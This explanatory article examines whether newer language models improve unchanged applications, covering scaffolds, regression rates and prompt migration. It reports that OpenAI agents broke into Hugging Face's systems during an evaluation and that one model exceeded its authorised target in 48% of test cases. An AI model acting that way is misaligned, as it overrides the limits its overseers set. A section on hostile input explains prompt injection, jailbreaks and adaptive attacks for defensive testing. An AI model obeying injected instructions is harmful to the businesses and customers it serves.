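Whether such settings are fair depends on what the test is for. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to every API user, but not scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. An experiment from the launch shows why specialised scaffolds are a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a scaffold that people had written for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. Retaining a model's reasoning, by contrast, helps with games that nobody has prepared for.

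Comparisons across releases therefore have to use the same scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard scaffold. On the standard scaffold, the improvement from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% was still very large.

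The same issue affects the reliability study, because Rabanser and colleagues accessed OpenAI's models through Chat Completions instead of the newer Responses interface, which OpenAI used to retain reasoning in the games. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark and warn that others could give quite different results. Better context management might remove some of the inconsistency they measured in OpenAI's models, but we can't tell how much from their experiments.

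### Whether the games were still unfamiliar

Each ARC-AGI-3 game may be new to a model even if the type of game is not. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder suggests the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles, without using the test games, but has no direct evidence that it did. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning.

Results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, support a more cautious reading. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on data from the same genre, though the results cannot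 establish what data Anthropic used.

The rise in scores could again reflect coverage rather than transferable skill. If practice on similar games explains much of it, newer models will improve less than the scores suggest at handling a retailer's unusual combination of vouchers and partial returns. The strongest evidence that such practice isn't the whole explanation is that models from several providers improved greatly within a few months, but all of those providers knew the format by then.

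ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. It claims that Astra surpassed people in efficiency, based on Astra needing fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels with the provider's context management. This is an easier standard than the launch scoring, which used the second-best of ten players.

### Size and reasoning time

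Larger models in the reliability study were generally more robust than smaller ones, and models that reason before acting were generally more reliable than those that don't. But small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The models also differ in age, provider and training, so these comparisons can't show what caused the differences.

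Running GPT-6 Astra at several reasoning settings gives cleaner evidence, since the model stays the same. On the standard scaffold, its score rose from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 38.6% at "medium", 54.8% at "high" and 62.7% at "max". But with reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2%, about twice its score at "low". The "max" run also cost less than the run without reasoning, at about $26,000 compared with about $50,000.

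With the provider's context management, every reasoning setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so reasoning time hardly mattered. On the standard scaffold, Astra probably used much of its extra reasoning to work out again what it had already learned. If a new model struggles on long tasks, developers could therefore check what their application discards between requests before paying for more reasoning.

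Extra reasoning may do less for sensitivity to wording. A model that misunderstands what a customer wants can reason carefully and still issue the wrong refund, though it may also notice the ambiguity and ask. The reliability study doesn't show which is more common, but it found no systematic relationship between a GAIA task's difficulty and how well models withstood changes to it. This suggests that robustness to small changes is at least partly separate from the ability to solve hard problems.

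### How new-task scores can soar while stability barely moves

The two sets of results mostly concern different models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the newest in the reliability study. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, while ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, gives 0.18% for Opus 4.7. There was therefore almost no progress on the games to explain across the models in the reliability study. Scores began to rise steeply with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, after the study's newest model had come out, so these results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra is any steadier under rewording than GPT-5.5.

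The two scores also have different amounts of room to grow. A model starting at 0.37% can gain almost 100 points, whereas one that keeps 90% of its accuracy under rewording can raise its ratio by only 0.10. And a level ratio can conceal a large gain in useful accuracy:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy after rewording | 36% | 72% |
| Ratio | 0.90 | 0.90 |
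| Robustness gap | 4 points | 8 points |

With these invented figures, customers who word their requests unusually get twice as many right answers from the new model as from the old one. Accuracy on ordinary wording has also doubled, so the ratio between the two accuracies is unchanged and the gap between them is twice as large.

Even if researchers measured both abilities in the same model, it could be better at one than the other. ARC-AGI-3 has no instructions to misread, and each move shows the player something about the rules, so a model can recover from a wrong guess. A customer's message may offer no such feedback. If the assistant takes "I want to send one back" to mean a refund when the customer wanted an exchange, every tool call may succeed, with no sign of the mistake until the customer complains.

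A model that solves a problem once may not solve it every time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its single-attempt accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of those right four times in five. The single-attempt figure alone would not show a builder how consistently the model answers. The test repeated the questions without rewording them, so it measures only part of what a customer-facing product needs.

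Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would automatically be reliable. They accept it for a model that is always right, since such a model is also perfectly consistent. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy, however, can fail in very different ways. One might always fail on partial returns, which the retailer can send to a person, while the other might fail one request in ten at random, which is much harder to guard against. This argument may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra on the games, where it had a perfect score, but few deployed products are close to 100% on their own traffic.

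### Hostile input as the worst case

The tests so far estimate how a model does on typical changes. An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. Let c(x, a) be 1 if the model handles message x correctly after change a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average-case accuracy = average over x and a of c(x, a)

worst-case accuracy = average over x of the minimum over a of c(x, a).

Suppose each message to the retailer has 10 possible rewordings, and the old model mishandles one of them. Its average-case accuracy is 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because an attacker can always find the rewording that fails. If each message instead has 100 rewordings and the new model mishandles one, its average-case accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is still zero. A model can therefore become much more robust to ordinary customers' wording without becoming safe from a determined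 attacker.

Attackers have limited time, so the number of attempts matters. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If an upgrade cut p from 2% to 0.5%, the attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts would fall from 87% to 39%, but over 1,000 attempts it would still be 99.3%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so this formula underestimates their chance of success.

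Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude prompt injections and jailbreaks from their measurements. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that the application reads, such as a customer's message or a web page. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to break its provider's rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Rabanser and colleagues cite, reports that stronger, adaptive attacks bypassed defences against both. A fixed list of old attacks is an especially poor test if the provider trained the new model to resist those attacks.

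Two models' attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers have the same goal, number of attempts and freedom to adapt, and the models have the same tools and permissions. For example, an attacker who injects an instruction has much less to exploit in an assistant that can only draft a refund than in one that can pay it.

The reliability study does test something close to hostile input, though mild. On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked whether agents gave in to emotional appeals, false claims of authority or threats to complain, and whether they made wrong payments, made unauthorised changes or skipped identity checks. The newest leading models had markedly fewer violations across all these rules combined, and wrong payments were the most common kind. This is encouraging for a retailer facing pushy customers, but the simulated customers were not searching for weaknesses, and GPT-4o can make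 mistakes as a judge.

A test of whether models stay within their permissions gives more precise figures, though it also involves no attacker. OpenAI built it after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The fall is large, but Astra's true rate may not be zero. If there had been 100 cases, a true rate of 3% would still produce no violations about one time in 20. A model that stays within its permissions on such tasks could still follow an instruction hidden in a customer's email.

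### Resistance in the model and filters around it

OpenAI specifies that GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% was without production safeguards, the protections that the company adds around a model in its products. The distinction is important because an attack may fail for either of two reasons: the model refuses the instruction, or a filter blocks the input or output. If the model obeys a share m of attacks and the filter misses a share f of those, the share that succeeds is

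s = m × f.

Suppose the old model obeys 10% of attacks and its filter misses half of those, so 5% succeed. The provider then releases a new model that also obeys 10%, with a filter that misses only a tenth of those, so 1% succeed. A test of the whole service would show a fivefold improvement, although the new model is no more resistant than the old one.

The retailer benefits from the lower success rate whatever its source, but the source matters when something changes. A provider can update its filters while the model's snapshot stays the same, so resistance may rise or fall without an upgrade. Someone who runs an open model on their own servers may have no provider filter. Filters are usually built to detect particular kinds of content, such as instructions for making weapons. A hidden request for a £45 refund resembles an ordinary transaction, so the model or the retailer's own software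 probably has to stop it.

Greater size and longer reasoning could each make a model more or less robust. A more capable model might be better at recognising that an instruction came from a customer and not from the retailer, but it might also be better at carrying out the instruction if it is deceived. Ren and colleagues found that training on reasoning examples made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which is one reason not to assume that longer reasoning makes models more resistant.

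The builder of the retailer's application can compare models by placing unauthorised refund requests in test messages and counting how many refunds the application issues. Running the same messages on the old and new models shows whether known weaknesses remain. Testers should then spend equal time looking for new weaknesses in each model. The builder can also have ordinary software reject any refund above the amount on the order record. That limit works the same way whichever model the application uses and however the attacker words the request.

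## What an unchanged application gains from a new model

If the retailer's builder changes only the model's name, the prompt, tools, parser and chosen settings stay the same. Any improvement then depends partly on how well software written for the old model suits the new one.

### Measuring the gain in the application

Let A_ID and A_OOD be the shares of familiar and unfamiliar messages (again last year's and the phone app's) that the whole application handles correctly. These figures can be lower than the model's own accuracy because a right answer counts only if it gets through the rest of the software. With all of the builder's code fixed, the two gains from an upgrade are

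G_ID = A_ID(new) − A_ID(old)

G_OOD = A_OOD(new) − A_OOD(old).

The difference G_OOD − G_ID is the number of points by which the upgrade narrows the application's robustness gap. It is positive if the upgrade helps more with unfamiliar messages than with familiar ones.

Suppose the old model correctly classifies 80% of familiar messages and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and the parser can read all its answers. The new model correctly classifies 88% and 74%, but it sometimes writes a sentence before the category, so the parser rejects a tenth of its correct answers.

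| | Old model | New model, all answers readable | New model, a tenth of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar messages | 80.0% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| Unfamiliar messages | 60.0% | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| ID gain | – | +8.0 points | −0.8 points |
| OOD gain | – | +14.0 points | +6.6 points |
| OOD gain minus ID gain | – | +6.0 points | +7.4 points |

A little under half of the model's out-of-distribution gain reaches customers, and the assistant gets slightly worse at familiar messages. The upgrade helps overall if more than about 11% of messages are unfamiliar.

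The last row rises from 6.0 to 7.4 points even though the parser's rejections make the application worse on both kinds of message. This happens because losing a tenth of the correct answers lowers accuracy by more points on the kind of message that had more correct answers. A narrower gap is no better a guide to upgrading the application than it was to upgrading the model alone.

The parser may also reject answers to some kinds of messages more often than others. If it read every answer to familiar messages but rejected a fifth of the correct answers to unfamiliar ones, the application would score 88.0% on familiar messages and 59.2% on unfamiliar ones. A builder who reran only last year's messages would see the full 8-point gain and miss the small loss among app customers.

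### How old software can block a gain

A new model may respond differently to the same instructions. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 checks its own work unprompted, so an old instruction to double-check makes it check too much. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as more concise than GPT-5.5, so "Be concise" can make its replies too short. Opus 5 writes longer replies than its predecessor, so "Be concise" may be more useful for that model.

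An application may also depend on guesses that the old model made and the new one doesn't. In 2023, the company Tursio built a product on GPT-4-32k that turns business questions into database searches. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when the company ran its old prompts on newer models. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so when a user asked how something had changed "over time", it often failed to sort the results by date because the prompt hadn't told it to. The old model passed 100% of Tursio's tests, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%.

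Those percentages can only show losses, because Tursio had refined its prompts until the old model passed every test. The tests don't show whether GPT-4.1 was better at questions that the old model got wrong. Small losses can matter in a product like this, since each question triggers 33 model calls on average. If an upgrade caused an extra error in 0.5% of calls, independently, about 15% of questions would involve at least one such error.

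Changes in output format can also block a gain. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes gave answers that Tursio's parser could not read, or wrote remarks such as "could not find" where the software expected data. GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and Markdown, which marks formatting with symbols. If the retailer's email software sends drafts as plain text, customers might see stray asterisks in an otherwise good answer.

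Some changes in a model's defaults can improve an unchanged application. Claude Opus 4.8 does no extra reasoning unless a request turns it on, while Opus 5 reasons by default, so the application may benefit from reasoning that its builder never requested. However, reasoning counts towards the builder's limit on output length. If the limit is 500 tokens and the reply needs 200, the reply gets cut short when reasoning takes more than 300. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes requests that run out of tokens before the model writes any text for the user.

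These models set their own amount of reasoning, and they probably reason more on difficult messages. A tight limit would then tend to cut off the answers that the new model had improved most. That would produce the uneven losses in the last example, where the test on familiar messages looks fine.

An application can also miss a gain by discarding information that the new model could use. By default, GPT-5.6 uses its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation only if the application sends that reasoning back or refers to the previous response. Retained reasoning made a large difference in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but an older application that resends only the visible conversation doesn't benefit from it.

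### Relevance judges with fixed prompts

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well a prompt carries over between versions of a model. The application was a relevance judge, which grades how well a passage answers a search query on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. Researchers use such judges to evaluate search engines without paying people to read every result. The study compared the models' grades with human ones for queries from the 2019 and 2020 editions of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations.

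They used two existing methods. UMBRELA gives the model a single prompt with grading criteria and a procedure to follow. EXAM first generates a set of questions about each query, then has the model rate how well a passage answers each one, and converts the ratings into a grade. The earliest model in each family wrote the questions, and its successors reused them. The table shows how often the grade exactly matched the human one on the 2019 queries.

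| Successive versions | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5, 3.1, 3.5 | 45.1%, 46.8%, 54.1% | 44.6%, 52.1%, 52.7% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5, 3.5, 3.8 | 42.7%, 47.6%, 46.7% | 44.8%, 52.2%, 52.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini | 55.8%, 35.6% | 39.0%, 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | 58.1%, 42.8%, 36.1% | 47.9%, 15.2%, 56.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, 3 8B, 3.1 8B | 22.0%, 23.0%, 35.9% | 7.6%, 14.1%, 31.1% |

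Gemini Flash Lite and Llama improved with every release under both methods. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lowered the score by about 20 points with UMBRELA but raised it by about 6 with EXAM. The same pattern appeared on the 2020 queries, though the gain with EXAM was only about one point. Teams using UMBRELA and EXAM would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about this upgrade. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 mini between those two models, although the study lists it first. It scored 45.8% with UMBRELA, so the decline probably happened over two releases.

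Exact match also doesn't measure how well a model orders passages. The correlation between GPT mini's UMBRELA grades and the human ones fell only from 0.609 to 0.557, so GPT-5 mini may have ordered the passages nearly as well but used different cutoffs between grades. That would hurt an application that acts on the exact grade much more than one that sorts passages by it. For Gemini Flash Lite, the correlation under EXAM fell from 0.321 to 0.233 while exact matches became more common, so even its steady gains depend on the choice of measure. A model can match more grades by giving the most common grade more often, without getting better at telling good passages from bad ones.

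To find out why judgements went wrong, Yu and colleagues collected cases from 2019 that an older Gemini Flash model had graded correctly and a newer one had not. They then had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the two models' written reasoning. With UMBRELA, the most common cause was giving too much weight to one detail of the passage (31.3%), followed by applying the criteria too strictly (13.9%). Only 4.6% were formatting errors. With EXAM, a third came from using too high a threshold for relevance, and 18.3% from grades that contradicted the model's own sound reasoning. The researchers checked a sample of 50 of these diagnoses by hand and agreed with them, but the model that made the diagnoses was also one of the models being examined.

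So changes in interpretation caused far more of these errors than unreadable output did. Format might matter more in a real unchanged application, because the researchers kept the prompts fixed but adapted their code to each commercial provider's interface, which fixed some of the mismatches that would break a product. Among older models, early Llama versions often gave no valid EXAM score, so part of Llama's improvement probably came from producing answers that the software could read.

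### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

The retailer's prompt may not include an instruction to mention how long a refund takes, because the old model always did so without one. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to such unstated requirements when the model changes.

They chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each, they listed 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, and wrote prompts that each stated 10 of them. A script or another language model then checked each output against all 20. The language model's verdicts agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

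Models often met requirements that nobody had stated. In 41.1% of cases, they did so at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply only in certain situations. Opening with a summary, for example, suits most tasks, while a visa reminder is relevant only to some trips.

The researchers then compared three versions of GPT-4o with one another, and three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each update, they measured how the success rate changed for every combination of prompt and requirement. Most rates held steady or improved, but 22.9% fell. When the prompt didn't state a requirement, its success rate fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt did. Even the update from the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to the August 2024 snapshot made the model 48% less likely to write text that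 was easy to skim.

The 22.9% figure includes some small falls, and each task had only 200 examples, so chance may account for part of it. Chance is less likely to explain the difference in falls above 20%. That difference is also what we would expect if providers train successive models to follow instructions better but feel free to change how the models behave without instructions.

There is reason to expect that models meet unstated requirements less reliably on unfamiliar inputs, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. A builder usually adds an instruction after seeing something go wrong, so the prompt covers the situations that came up in testing. In other situations, the assistant depends more on the model's default behaviour, which an upgrade is more likely to change. Stating every requirement is not a simple fix, because models follow each instruction less reliably as the list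 gets longer.

### An early case with two kinds of text

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, on labelling text as toxic or non-toxic. They used four prompts on general web comments and on GitHub discussions among programmers, adapting the wording slightly to each collection. These models are long out of date, but this is one of the few studies of model updates to report results on two clearly different kinds of input.

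Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the web comments by 11.8 points, averaged over the prompts, and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8 points. For an application developed on web comments, the ID gain would be 11.8 points and the OOD gain −16.8, a difference of −28.6. If the application had been developed on GitHub discussions instead, the two gains would swap and the difference would be +28.6. The next change of this kind, from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, lowered average accuracy on web comments by about 20 points and raised it on GitHub discussions by about 9.

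Ma and colleagues suspect that a new training method caused the first change. Whatever the cause, the new model may just have become less likely to call anything toxic. Only 4.1% of the web comments were toxic, compared with 42.5% of the GitHub discussions, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9% on the first collection and 57.5% on the second. Across all the updates, 90% of the GitHub cases that went from right to wrong were toxic discussions, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, the update raised the model's threshold for calling a text toxic, rather than making it better at understanding one kind of text and worse at another. Whether that helped depended on the share of toxic texts in the collection.

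The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. In 55% of the updates, some prompts got better while others got worse on the same task. One silent update to gpt-3.5-turbo lowered the simplest prompt's accuracy on web comments from 76.7% to 67.1% but raised the accuracy of a prompt with two worked examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. A detailed prompt was the best choice for web comments under four successive models, but on the fifth it fell 8.7 points behind the prompt with examples.

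### Whether new models are drop-in replacements

Even a model that its provider calls a drop-in upgrade can require changes to an application. Anthropic calls Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8 but lists two breaking changes, which can stop existing software from working. It calls the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 "mostly drop-in" and lists four. In its guide to the Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic said that two larger jumps, from Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5, both required changes to the builder's code. OpenAI advised treating GPT-5.5 as "not a drop-in replacement" for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

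Whether Opus 5 is a drop-in upgrade depends on how the application's code reads responses, a detail that may not have mattered before. Suppose the retailer's software treats the first block of each response as the reply to the customer. With Opus 4.8 and no reasoning, that block is the reply. With Opus 5, the response can begin with a reasoning block whose text is empty by default, in which case the software finds nothing to send. Software that looks for the block labelled as text would work as before.

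OpenAI's newest models raise similar problems. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept requests with reasoning set to "none", and it supports tools only through the newer Responses interface. An assistant that uses a tool to look up parcels through the older Chat Completions interface therefore can't switch to it just by changing the model name. The first item on OpenAI's compatibility checklist for GPT-5.5 is whether the software can accept the new model name without changes to its code or interface.

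A rejected request is easy to notice because it returns an error immediately. Testing whether the answers are as good as before is harder. Anthropic says that Opus 5 should perform strongly on prompts written for Opus 4.7, but its migration guide gives no measured result for unchanged prompts. The relevance study doesn't test that claim either, since it covered Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models. It does show that keeping a prompt can lead to much worse results even when the software runs without errors.

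Small version upgrades seem safer. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) used ChatGPT to score programmers' prompts, and the service moved from version 5.1 to 5.2 partway through. The researchers compared both versions' scores with human scores and found no systematic difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because version 5.2 scored just 43 prompts, none of which version 5.1 had scored.

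### Studies that vary both the model and the inputs

To measure the ID and OOD gains, a study must run the same application with the old and new models and record each model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Most studies do only part of this.

| Study | Compares successive models | Compares familiar with shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No |
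| Tripathi and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | Two collections, not designed as a shift |
| *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts* | No | Yes |
| *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* | Several models, not a series of upgrades | Yes |

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) tested three open models in 64 settings where users' prompts came from a later period than the training data. A longer gap between the two periods made the prompts differ more, which made the models perform worse. An application that keeps its old model can therefore lose accuracy as its users change, so a builder should compare the old and new models on current prompts.

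*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models predict the output of 684 short programs, first with the inputs from a public benchmark and then with altered ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points on the altered inputs. GPT-5.2 lost 19.5 points, more than any other model, including the smaller GPT-5 Nano from an earlier release. Moving from GPT-5 Nano to GPT-5.2 would not be a typical upgrade, but the result shows that a newer model is not necessarily more robust.

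The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues came closest to the full comparison, since it varied both the models and the tasks. But its capped ratios don't show the separate gains, and its scaffolds were research software that no one had spent two years fitting to an older model. How much of the gain from a new model remains in a product with years of such fitting is still an open question.

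A builder can measure this for one product, but it takes more graded messages than one might expect. Suppose the retailer grades 400 familiar and 400 unfamiliar messages with each model and gets the figures in the example with the parser. If the four samples are independent, the OOD gain of 6.6 points has a 95% range of roughly 0 to 13 points. The difference between the two gains, 7.4 points, has a wider range, about −1 to 16, because it combines the errors of all four measurements. Grading four times as many messages would halve the width of these ranges. Running the same messages through both models would usually narrow them too, since messages that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

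## Cases that get worse when the average improves

Suppose the retailer tests the old and new models on the same 1,000 messages. The old model gets 800 right. The new model gets 70 of the other 200 right, but gets 40 wrong that the old model got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

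Accuracy rises by 3 points, from 80% to 83%. The 40 broken cases are negative flips, and the negative flip rate is

NFR = P(new wrong | old right) = 40/800 = 5%.

The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between repaired and broken cases, so it doesn't determine the negative flip rate. The same 3-point rise could come from 30 repairs and no broken cases, or from 200 repairs and 170 broken cases, a negative flip rate of 21%. Some researchers divide by all cases instead of the formerly correct ones, which gives 4% in the earlier example.

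Broken cases can also cost more than repaired ones save. If each of the 40 is a wrong refund that costs £10 to correct, and each of the 70 repairs saves £2 of staff time, the upgrade costs the retailer a net £260 per thousand messages. People also adapt to a model's weaknesses. Staff who know that the assistant mishandles gift orders will check those and trust the rest. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a change from one wrong answer to another can hurt users, because they may have found ways to cope with the old mistake.

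The regression rate can differ greatly between prompts. When Yu and colleagues moved their relevance judge from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose with both prompts, but the regression rate was 4.8% with one and 11.5% with the other.

### Why a single run misleads

The simplest way to count negative flips is to run each model once and compare the answers. But the same model can give different answers to the same input, partly because it normally chooses each token with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but results can vary even when it is set to zero.

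*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared two runs of the same model at temperature zero, and 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests models that operate a computer, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. More runs expose more unstable cases. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) ran GPT-5.1 with tools four times on 200 chemistry-simulation questions, and the model answered 59% of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

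Running the same model twice can produce negative flips, where a right answer is followed by a wrong one. If the model gets a case right with probability p, two independent runs will show a negative flip with probability p(1 − p), which is 9% when p is 0.9 and 25% when p is 0.5. A single comparison can also miss a real decline. If the old model gets a case right 90% of the time and the new one 50%, one run of each will show a negative flip only 45% of the time.

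In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured both kinds of error in small open models by asking each model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% with Llama 3 to 38.6% with Llama 3.1. For each question, Cacioli divided the change in the share of right answers by an estimate of random error, and called the change reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96. Clinical psychologists use this index to judge whether a patient has really improved.

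Single runs at temperature zero showed a change on 329 questions, but repeated runs found no reliable change on 83 of them. The single runs also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. The paper's abstract says single runs wrongly flagged 25% of unchanged questions, but those 83 are 25% of the flagged questions and only about 5% of the unchanged ones.

Even the corrected figures are uncertain. Cacioli used one estimate of random error for every question, and it is too small for questions that a model gets right about half the time. For the Llama pair, a change of two right answers out of ten counted as reliable, but if both models had exactly a 50% chance of getting a question right, a change at least that large would occur by luck about half the time. The paper also gives two different totals for the reliably changed Llama questions, 426 and 591.

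The results by subject may be more useful to a builder. Compared with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 improved on more questions than it lost in economics, law and psychology, but lost more than it gained in physics. A builder with a physics application would have had a good reason to keep Llama 3, even though Llama 3.1 had a higher average. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, performance fell in law.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

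Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did a more demanding version of this experiment on commercial models. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. The questions came from three public tests:

- SuperGPQA: 500 questions on graduate-level knowledge
- Omni-MATH hard: 100 olympiad mathematics problems
- IFBench: 300 prompts with exact instructions about the answer

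Xu and Wu set reasoning to medium for every model and changed only the model's name between runs, as a developer would when switching models in an otherwise unchanged application.

They counted a question as reliably improved or regressed only if its share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. This test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally likely to answer correctly. Testing hundreds of questions would produce some small probabilities by luck, so they also applied a correction that aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the accepted changes.

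The first test was usually the stricter one. A drop from 40 correct answers out of 50 to 30 is exactly 20 points, but it is not statistically significant after the correction. Lowering the size threshold to 10 points raised the share of changed questions by at most 2 percentage points in any comparison.

Xu and Wu then checked how many changes their procedure would find if nothing had changed. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, randomly relabelled 50 as old and 50 as new, and reran the analysis, repeating this 1,000 times. In every comparison, the share of "reliable" changes was 0.0% in at least 95% of the runs, so sampling luck is a very poor explanation for the results below.

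| Upgrade | Test | Change in accuracy | Questions improved | Questions regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
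| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison contains both improvements and regressions. Accuracy rose most on Omni-MATH, by 7.3 points, but answers to 6% of the problems got reliably worse. Regression rates like this one are shares of all questions, so they understate the risk to cases that used to work. GPT-5.4 answered Omni-MATH problems correctly only 45.7% of the time, and a problem it never solved could not regress.

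The share of cases that regress also depends heavily on the starting model. On Omni-MATH, a builder moving directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol would see 5% of problems regress. A builder who had already moved to GPT-5.5 would see 15% regress, because GPT-5.6 Sol lost some of GPT-5.5's gains. A provider's comparison with an older model may therefore be a poor guide to the upgrade a particular builder is considering.

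From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy on IFBench fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, which checks each answer as written, but by only 0.04 points under loose scoring, which repeats the checks after removing some surface formatting. A retailer whose parser requires an exact format would therefore see the full loss, while one with a more tolerant parser might hardly notice it. Individual questions could still have regressed under loose scoring despite the near-zero average change, but Xu and Wu classified the questions only by strict scores.

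A builder who saw only one answer per question from each model would have missed more than half of the reliable regressions. Across the nine comparisons, 202 results had reliably regressed, but the single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of them. They stayed the same in 105 and went from wrong to right in 10. In total, the single answers went from right to wrong 175 times. Only half of those changes were reliable regressions, and eight were on questions where the new model had reliably improved.

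These shares do not apply to all workloads. Xu and Wu wanted questions on which results could change, so they screened 11 tests and kept only those where at least 35% of sampled questions were unsettled. A question counted as unsettled if at least one model answered it correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. They dropped MMLU-Pro because only 7% of its sampled questions were unsettled. If the retailer's assistant almost always gets routine messages right, an upgrade will probably change the outcome on fewer of them.

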